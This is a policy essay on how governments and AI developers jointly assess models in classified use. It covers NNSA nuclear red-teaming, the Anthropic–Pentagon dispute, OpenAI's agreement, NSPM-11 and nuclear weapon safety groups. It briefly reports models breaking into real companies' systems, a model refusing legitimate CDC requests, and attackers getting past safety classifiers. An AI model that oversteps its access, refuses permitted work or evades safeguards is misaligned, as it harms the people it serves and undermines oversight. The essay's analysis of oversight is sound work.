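A bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. A model also cannot repeat secret weapons data it was not trained on, so a reassuring result from NNSA's red-teaming might mean only that the model lacked that data. Such a result would be little evidence of how thorough the testers had been.

These points justify some scepticism about the danger from the Claude models of 2024, but they are weaker as reasons not to test. A capable model might combine public facts into something the government would classify, and each new model is better at this than the last. A clean result for Claude 3 Sonnet is no evidence about its successors, so the tests need repeating for as long as the models improve.

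Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) raise a different concern in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They object to plans by AI companies and the nuclear industry to use language models to draft reactor licence applications. The models would need sensitive technical data, and much of the knowledge behind nuclear power also applies to nuclear weapons. A model trained on such data could retain it, and attackers could then extract it. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that attackers can get around any safeguard added to a model.

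NNSA's arrangement addresses part of this. Government specialists supplied the expertise the company lacked, and they gave it a list of warning signs so that they would not have to share the secrets. The objection about attackers still stands. A classifier that misses one harmful prompt in 20 when nobody is trying to fool it will probably miss more when someone is. However, an attacker who cannot see its labels will find it harder to learn which disguises work.

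Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that language models make too many subtle mistakes for nuclear work. This is in some tension with their concern that models could help someone build a bomb, since mistakes would hinder a bomb-maker as well as a licensing engineer. Both concerns can hold if a model leaks accurate documents that someone has fed into it, which is why they worry most about companies acquiring nuclear data. If they are right, a government that wants to reduce the danger should monitor the data that goes into models at least as closely as their outputs.

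### The British institute

Britain gave the job of testing to a civil body, the AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science and technology department and works with the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Companies give it access to unreleased models by agreement. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They published a report on the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and on how well its safeguards held up.

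NNSA has unmatched knowledge of nuclear weapons but published nothing about what its testers found. The British institute covers several dangers and tells the public more, but it has to rely on other parts of government for the most sensitive classified information. Neither can make a company hand over a model. In late 2026 the British institute was far better funded than the Commerce Department's centre.

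### After the order to stop using Anthropic

The NNSA partnership ran into trouble over a dispute unrelated to its testing of Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Agencies had six months to phase the models out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

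Anthropic's public safety documents changed during the same months, but they do not settle whether NNSA kept testing. The contents list of Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned only chemical and biological weapons in its summary of these evaluations. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assessed the models against chemical and biological weapons thresholds and had no nuclear heading in its contents list. Anthropic had kept NNSA's findings confidential from the start, so the missing heading is weak evidence that the tests had ended. Anthropic also lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department, but that phrase may refer only to building it.

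Trump's order did not end all classified work with the company. In June a US official confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of them within hours. Officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's help when it was useful enough. But NNSA's access to the models and Anthropic's access to NNSA's knowledge had depended on goodwill, and a dispute in another department was enough to put both under review.

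### Misuse by the public and failure in government use

NNSA's specialists asked whether a member of the public could use Claude to do harm. They used their classified knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer would be if a malicious person had it. This risk is separate from the risk that the government relies on a wrong answer.

The Energy Department also has reason to ask how reliable Claude is, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, decided to give Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists nuclear deterrence among the research fields the expansion would support. A classifier that catches spies doesn't protect a Livermore physicist from accepting a figure Claude invented. It might also flag the physicist's legitimate questions, which could look much like a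 bomb-maker's.

Guerra and Khlaaf describe how such an error could get through in reactor licensing. A model can produce text that looks convincing and follows the rules but contains a subtle mistake or omission. Reviewers tend to trust a machine's output, so even experts may overlook the flaw. Checking carefully enough to catch it could take longer than writing the document without AI. Weapons research differs from licensing in many ways, but its reviewers are presumably no less likely to trust a fluent answer.

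The method NNSA and Anthropic used might also work for these failures. Livermore could describe the kinds of task in which its staff rely on Claude, leaving out the secret details. Anthropic could invent similar tasks and measure how often the model gets them wrong, and cleared scientists could check that the invented tasks resemble the real ones. But Livermore's part would be harder than NNSA's was. For the classifier, NNSA only had to confirm whether a prompt was harmful or benign. Livermore would have to estimate how much damage each kind of error could do and who would catch it, and it might be unable to share those estimates with the engineers who have to decide which errors to fix first.

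## AI company staff inside classified deployments

Livermore could more easily share its estimates if the developer's engineers had clearances and worked beside the people using the model. OpenAI agreed to such an arrangement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon for months over who decides what a model is fit to do. In June Trump issued rules for all national security agencies that settled much of that argument in the government's favour.

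### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the company's account of the deal. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes on classified systems. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field such as drones, and runs its own "safety stack" of filters and other safeguards around them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help government users, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

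OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published bars the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The published text gives a date for one of those rules, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on board, which a cloud contract rules out. The cloud limit helps, but a remote model could still choose targets for a weapon with a working data link.

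On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because the model could fail without anyone breaking the clause, for example by collecting records on 50 other people when an analyst asks about one.

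### What the staff can see and stop

OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. To do so, it must examine the requests, the answers or both, but OpenAI does not say whether its staff read them or see only the output of classifiers. A count of blocked requests might expose misuse, but it would reveal little about cases where a duty officer believed a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also does not say whether its staff learn what users did with the answers.

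The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an account of Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems that the government did not dispute. After supplying a fixed model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new version, and Anthropic answered their questions.

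Anthropic told the court that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The government's counterexample was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version had refused some legitimate requests in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix that. Users notice a refusal and can complain about it, but an invented fact is harder to spot. Claude certainly invented some facts in two years of government use, so the lack of complaints probably means users didn't notice these errors or didn't report them.

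Cleared researchers could catch more of these errors, but they need someone to report them to. OpenAI's account doesn't name an official who must hear their warnings, or an outside body they could approach if that official ignored one. Congress is one possibility, but on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The law firm Crowell & Moring, whose *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) analyses the June rules, says contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked a company about a researcher's warning, the company would therefore have to alert the officials concerned.

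The staff have no stated power to stop a mission. OpenAI can keep its filters running, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. These powers address misuse, but ending a contract is a poor way to deal with a model that ignores evidence in one kind of task.

The Pentagon also planned a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI announced this on 2 March and said it would take part. The operational staff would be the most valuable members for a joint assessment. But OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue on new capabilities, privacy and national security, and did not mention failures or access to classified incident reports. It gave no date for a first meeting, and its announcement does not show that the group met.

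### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

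Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He presented the company's limits on these uses as based on its knowledge of how the models behave, and said he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. He also argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. A joint assessment could have tested the claims about reliability, but it could not have settled who should decide how much surveillance is acceptable.

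The Pentagon argued that officials answerable to the president decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not overrule them when the law permits an operation. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, objected to a company embedding itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over their use. There was also a practical worry about delay. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the proposal was a poor one, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call.

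Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Nobody has established whether the executive was asking about ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. A developer trying to learn how users rely on its model would have to ask much the same questions.

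On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the label on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March under two laws.

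### The risk assessment and the courts

Pentagon regulations for one of those laws require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead, saying a reorganisation had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. He finished the four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

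The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case came to depend on distrust of Anthropic.

On 27 August the district court set aside the label under the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. The court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. It also noted that the government had offered no evidence that testing before deployment would miss a planted fault.

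A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. It rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which the majority read as covering manipulation of a product even when done with good motives. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use a model that never changed. The court also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deception or subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

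The district court probably expected too much of testing. Anthropic's tests before release missed the recklessness that later led its models to break into real companies, and a deliberately hidden fault could be harder to find. But every supplier's tests have this problem. At the appeal hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority emphasized how unpredictable such models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but replacing Claude with another company's model would not remove that unpredictability.

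The label under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

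The dispute also affected the NNSA, whose specialists had tested Claude for nuclear dangers. The agency told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The district court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but did not specify in its ruling which NNSA work had stopped or whether that work resumed.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Its new rules cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. They affect many developers, because the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

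Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working when conditions change, including to ones its designers did not intend. Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability means that they can monitor what it does and correct it. Reliability and robustness depend on the conditions of the mission.

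The memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's NSM-25 of 2024, which had directed agencies to account for known failure modes. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that this also removed a framework of banned uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk. It finds nothing equivalent in the new text. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the testing requirements as a sign of greater caution, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. The comparison depends on the detailed rules, which the memorandum left agencies to write.

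| Task | Who leads it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of war | 3 September |
| Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| Plan computing resources, including a range for testing AI | White House science adviser and budget office | 3 September |
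| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risk | Intelligence director, secretary of war and NSA director | 3 October |
| Submit common test methods | Secretary of war, through the NSA, and the intelligence director | 3 October |
| Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the federal personnel office | 3 October |

A classified annex was also due by 3 September. It is not yet clear whether the agencies met these dates. The memorandum does not require them to announce that they have finished, and it allows them to classify the test methods. A developer without access might not know which tests its model has to pass.

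*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, presents assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of trying to gain leverage over technology that the government cannot build itself. Agencies can use contracts, competing suppliers and their own testing to make companies meet the standard. He warns that the standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to keep the promises of accountability, and asks what the country gains by cutting itself off from one of the leading AI companies. His doubt about trust supports Nguyen's call for independent evaluation, because evaluators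 outside the administration's control become more valuable if people doubt its good faith.

### A fault found after deployment

Suppose a warning centre is already using a model on a classified network when the developer finds that the model, once it has reached a conclusion, tends to ignore later reports that contradict it. The developer can tell the agency, but NSPM-11 does not require the developer to do so or the agency to reply. The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term again. The classified annex may assign this work to someone.

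The developer might want to switch off the affected function until it has a fix. But agencies must ensure that no company is able to prevent the use of a system, disable it or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen takes this to mean that a company may do any of these things with approval. The wording is less clear, because the phrase about approval follows only the part about changing the system. On a strict reading, a company that has an emergency switch breaks the rule even if it never uses the switch.

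This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agreement. A classifier that blocks a type of request prevents some use of the system, and updating it could well count as a material change. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, while the memorandum directs agencies to secure their own control through contracts or other means. If the Pentagon applies the rule to the filters, cleared researchers who find a fault will need permission to install even a temporary fix.

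Correcting a fault in a model that is static once deployed, like Anthropic's, requires a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider must test before anyone uses it. Until they finish, the unit has to keep using the faulty model or work without one.

It makes sense to require approval, because a repair can introduce a new fault and a unit may have adapted its procedures to the old one. If the centre's staff already check late reports by hand, an unannounced update on the night of a crisis could be more dangerous than the fault. The approval step would also be a good time for a joint assessment, in which the developer explains when the fault occurs and the centre explains what harm it would do. But the memorandum doesn't specify who gives approval, how quickly they must decide or whether they must consult the unit.

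Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Reporting a fault should not count as such conduct, since the policies require reliable systems. A company takes a greater risk if it also insists that nobody use the model for a certain task until the fault is fixed. Anthropic lost its place after insisting on limits that it justified partly on grounds of reliability, so other developers will probably phrase such limits as advice.

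Agencies may waive the termination rule for up to a year at a time, including for testing, so they could keep an excluded company on to help assess its own model.

### Employees as assessors

OpenAI pays its researchers and decides what they work on, so they have no independence from the company. Their access also depends on the government, which grants their clearances and can end the contract. They may still give excellent advice, but it would take an unusually determined researcher to report a finding that embarrasses both OpenAI and the government.

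Companies also face financial pressure to keep quiet. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Even so, OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They could do so because the dispute was public, whereas a researcher worried about a secret mission could not publish a brief about it.

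The planned reserve of outside experts might provide people who don't work for the model's developer. Crowell & Moring points out that the memorandum doesn't explain the reserve's terms, including how members would handle their employers' confidential information. The firm also wonders whether joining will become an unspoken condition of doing business with the government. If the reserve recruits mainly from the companies that supply the models, its members will have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's researchers.

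This arrangement is most promising for information access. OpenAI's agreement could put its safety researchers beside the people who rely on the model, which the NSA's pre-release cyber tests and the NNSA's nuclear red-teaming did not do. Conversations there might turn up scenarios that neither side would have thought to test. But researchers have access only by permission, and the published terms give them no right to incident reports, the commander's estimate of the damage, or an answer when they report a fault.

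OpenAI described the deal when it began, so its account does not cover whether the researchers have since found faults or whether anyone has acted on them. To judge their work, an outsider would need a record of the faults they reported and how the Pentagon responded, but the published agreement does not require anyone to keep such a record.

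## How weapons laboratories and the military judge nuclear weapons together

The military's Nuclear Weapon System Safety Groups are the closest precedent for a joint assessment of AI. Engineers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories know how a warhead can fail, and the services know how their crews store, move, load and guard it. Judging the danger of a fire on a bomber base takes both kinds of knowledge, and much of each is secret. The Pentagon requires every military department to report by 1 July each year which problems found by its safety groups it has not yet corrected.

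In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) dates the first Air Force study group to 1957 and 1958 and says the studies became an established process in 1960. He worked on the safety and control of nuclear weapons for three decades, much of that time at Sandia.

### Who sits on a safety group

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), amended in 2021, sets out the procedure. The military department responsible for a weapon convenes a group for each study and picks the chair, normally a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equal rank. The members come from the military departments, Strategic Command (which is in charge of nuclear forces), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (which advises the Pentagon on weapons of mass destruction) and, by agreement, the Energy Department. They must have long experience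 of nuclear weapons and no direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the one they are studying. Under an older US Air Force rule, the chair voted only to break a tie.

The weapon's designers cannot vote in the group. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of Defense* (2009) requires the department's member to be a government official, which excludes laboratory scientists employed by the contractors that run the laboratories. Each laboratory typically sends a technical adviser instead, who can join the discussion and submit findings through the member. The department's test of independence is stricter than the Pentagon's, because its member must never have been responsible for designing, developing, producing or testing the weapon and must not have the job of defending it. The group can therefore question the people who know the design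 best without letting them judge their own work.

### What the group sees and when

The first study comes after the two departments have defined the design and estimated its cost, but before full engineering begins, when changes are still fairly cheap. Another is timed so that the weapon's safety rules are in force 60 days before it enters service. The group reviews the weapon again in its second year of service and then at least every five years. An accident, a modification or a new way of operating can prompt a special study at any time. Five years between reviews is reasonable for a bomb that hardly changes, but it would be far too long for an AI model.

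At least 30 days before a study, the military department sends the members a description of the weapon, its safety features and the plan for operating it. The Energy Department supplies the warhead's history and identifies the environments in which the warhead's design alone cannot keep it safe. The group then watches crews at work, using training or inert weapons where possible. In effect, the designers describe the conditions in which the weapon could fail, and the group checks whether the crews' procedures could create those conditions. The group also receives summaries of past accidents and studies of how someone might launch the weapon by mistake or without authority.

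Need-to-know rules still apply within the group. The chair may see details of specific security weaknesses, but other members see them only if they need to. The group leaves anything it learns from those details out of its open findings.

The group has to decide whether the system meets four standards. They call for measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion when a weapon is in an accident or a crew jettisons it;
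2. deliberate arming, launching or release without proper authority;
3. inadvertent arming, launching or release, both in normal conditions and in credible accidents;
4. unauthorised access or actions that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

The fourth standard used to require only adequate security. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) rewrote it to cover access "by physical or digital means". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. "Prevent" here means to make an event as unlikely as possible, not to guarantee that it will never happen.

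A group can find that a system meets the standards, that it fails them, or that nobody can verify whether it meets them. The third finding keeps a lack of evidence from counting as a pass, but it does not necessarily stop operations. Even when a system fails the standards, the group may write rules that let crews keep using it "with an identified vulnerability". The group must then describe the accident it has in mind, the events that could lead to it and, if known, how the weapon would respond. If the danger is immediate, the chair can recommend stopping operations.

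### Where the findings go

Every member signs the report, and afterwards nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. Members who disagree attach a signed minority opinion in the same format as the main findings. Stevens traces this provision to 1960.

The report goes first to the military department that convened the group. The department accepts or rejects each recommendation, giving its reasons, and attaches the original to its own report. Copies also go to the organisations that supplied the members. New or altered safety rules then go to the NNSA and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, and finally to the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition for approval. The timetable allows 60 days between the end of the study and the distribution of new rules.

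The Pentagon has more say over these rules than the Energy Department. It must resolve any objection from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before the under secretary approves a rule, but it need only consider objections from the NNSA. The NNSA can, however, take a dispute to the Nuclear Weapons Council, on which both departments sit, and the Pentagon must resolve criticism from the council's safety committee.

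Each group disbands once the military department accepts its report, and it has no oversight power. The annual July report makes it harder to drop a recommendation unnoticed, but the department that has to act on the recommendation also writes the July report. The groups have excellent access to information and a protected right to dissent, but they depend on the service they assess to convene them and to act on their findings.

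### One in a million

In 1968 the Pentagon added numerical limits. Carl Walske, who chaired its liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them out in letters to the commission, the civilian agency then in charge of building nuclear weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces the text.

| Situation | Event | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
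| Normal storage and operation | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal environment | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| The high explosive detonates from a single point | Nuclear yield above that of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million |

The first two limits apply before launch or, for a bomb, before the signal that prepares it for arming. The Pentagon's manual still contained all three limits in 2021.

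No laboratory could confirm such figures by setting fire to weapons and counting the explosions. If a device fails with probability p, the chance that it survives n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below p, engineers need a run of roughly

n = 3/p

tests without a failure. For one in a million, that means three million staged accidents, each with a separate weapon. For one in a thousand, it means about 3,000 tests, which is feasible for a small component.

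Sandia's solution, developed by 1972, was to make the weapon's safety depend on a few components that Sandia could test. Engineers put the electrical parts needed for detonation inside a sealed barrier. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific code from the crew, and the other when it senses motion that matches the weapon's proper flight. The weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor. It is designed to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so that in a fire the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong links stop protecting it.

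Tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would hold in all but one in a thousand cases, across a very broad range of accidents. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which meets the limit. Everything depends on independence. Suppose that 1% of one link's failures have a cause that would also defeat the other, such as a crushing impact that nobody foresaw. The chance of both failing rises to about 11 in a million, 11 times the limit, although each link is still as good as its tests showed. This is why the designers made the links respond to different signals.

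A commander who relies on an analyst to catch an AI model's errors cannot assume that the analyst's errors are independent of the model's, because the analyst is most likely to miss the model's most convincing mistakes.

The physicists who reviewed the programme for Congress in 1990 did not think anyone could prove that a weapon met the limits in every contingency, and they saw nothing "magic" about one in a million. They thought the analysis was most useful for finding the largest dangers so that engineers could remove them. They also knew that some earlier calculations had been misleading. Until about 1987, computers could model an accidental detonation only in two dimensions. Three-dimensional models then showed that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was higher than the laboratories had believed.

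### The Fowler letter

In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, who managed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Fowler told him that none of the nuclear weapons then carried by aircraft fully met current safety requirements for accidents. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces the letter.

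The designers had reasonably expected the weapons to spend most of their lives in storage bunkers, with brief journeys in between. The requirements for some weapons had named fire as the only abnormal environment. In the early 1960s the Air Force began keeping many of the weapons on aircraft that were ready to take off, where fires and crashes were much more likely, but nobody rechecked the designs against the new conditions.

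Fowler described how, in an accident, charred plastic or melted solder could carry current around the safety devices, and stray voltage could operate the devices themselves. In many earlier incidents, faulty electrical signals had moved the switches that made bombs ready. The 1968 limits did little to address this danger, because they covered only failures that occurred without any input signals other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring. A weapon could therefore meet the limits and still be vulnerable to a short circuit in the aircraft.

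Sandia could no longer predict that the weapons would stay safe, which was enough to fail the requirement, though he did not claim that they were likely to explode. He recommended retiring some weapons or fitting them with two independent safety devices, and replacing others with newer designs, over the following decade. The weapons to retire or refit included the W69, the warhead of the SRAM, a short-range missile that strategic bombers carried.

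Progress was slow even by that timetable. The first bomb with the new safety system entered service in 1977, but the departments did not start modifying older weapons until 1984. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark called that delay "distressing", because the technology had existed since 1973. In 1988 an Energy Department review led by Gordon Moe found that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would stay unacceptably high until the departments resolved the known problems. At the start of 1990 only about half of the stockpile had the new system. SRAM-A, as the missile was by then called, was still on alert without it.

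In September 1980 an engine fire broke out on a B-52 loaded with these missiles at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. It burned for about three hours while the wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

Some of the resistance came from Sandia itself, since technical experts can have as much to lose from a warning as the people who use the weapon. Robert Peurifoy, who ran weapon development there, had urged Fowler to write the warning. When the two men briefed the laboratory's other vice presidents in February 1974, opponents argued that refitting the weapons would damage Sandia's reputation by implying that it had been wrong about safety for years.

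The Pentagon's reasons were more practical. Money spent on an old bomb could not go to a new one, and the stockpile improvement budget gave priority to new weapons. Officials could always say that a replacement was coming, and when it was delayed, the old weapon stayed in service. They could also point out that no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, and that none had scattered plutonium in an accident since the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on alert in 1968. But cost alone cannot explain why SRAM-A stayed on alert until 1990, because some remedies needed no new hardware. A Sandia plan of 1977 included taking one bomb off normal peacetime alert and changing the safety rules so that crews would not load another weapon in peacetime.

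Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a group critical of the weapons programme, wrote in a tribute to Peurifoy that it took briefings to more than 5,000 people, two high-level scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé to remove the last weapons he considered unsafe.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, commissioned one of those reviews from three physicists: Sidney Drell of Stanford University, who chaired the panel; John Foster, a former director of Livermore; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They reported in December 1990.

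SRAM-A had come off alert six months earlier. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced the decision in June, after the press had reported the danger. Peurifoy had also briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the energy secretary. Publicity and pressure from Congress therefore deserve more credit for the decision than the panel's report. The panel went further, objecting that the missiles were still in the reserve stockpile. In a crisis, crews under great stress would load them onto bombers again, and the missiles would still have the same faults.

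The panel's most original work was on a newer weapon, the Trident II missile. The panel showed how a warhead, a missile and a handling procedure that each looked acceptable could be dangerous together. To fit the missile inside a submarine, designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate. The warheads used conventional high explosive, which can go off if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, compared with at least 1,200 for insensitive high explosive. The Navy also loaded missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached.

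If a crew dropped a missile, the motor might detonate and drive fragments into the warheads from the side. The explosive in a warhead might then go off at several points at once, which could spread plutonium or possibly produce a nuclear yield. The 1968 limit covers only detonation at one point, so a warhead could meet it and still be dangerous beside the motor.

The panel then worked out what each remedy would cost the Navy.

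| Change | Cost to the military |
|---|---|
| Use insensitive explosive in the warheads | About 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight, or a modest cut in the yield of each |
| Use a propellant that does not detonate in the third stage | Less than 4% of maximum range |
| Attach the warheads after loading the missile | A change to the Navy's standard procedure |

The last option would have removed the loading danger without redesigning anything. To find it, someone had to understand both how the motor could set off the warhead and what sailors did on the dock.

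In 1983 officials chose the conventional explosive because they wanted maximum range and thought the alternative would add little safety for weapons kept at sea. That was defensible at the time, but by 1990 both the calculations and the Cold War had changed. The panel pointed out that future arms treaties might reduce the number of warheads on each missile anyway, and a safer version of the missile could then fly further than the existing one.

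### What the panel could do

The safety groups had access to the same weapons as the panel and many of the same facts. But their task was to seek maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", which the services set. The panel could ask whether a few per cent of range was worth the risk, while a safety group would ordinarily have had to accept the range as given.

It also lacked the conflict of interest that the panel saw in the groups. The using service always chaired the groups at that time, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. A lieutenant colonel who declared an important missile unsafe would be telling the people who decided on promotions. Under the Pentagon's current manual, the military department can still choose the chair, but members must now form their judgments independently and the group must include minority opinions.

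Drell, Foster and Townes reported to Congress, which could hold hearings and withhold money. They published most of their argument and put the details of particular weapons in a classified section, so that outsiders could follow the reasoning about Trident without learning how to damage one. They could also compare all the weapons in the stockpile and see that the same delay affected many of them, which a group that studied one system and then disbanded would have had trouble noticing.

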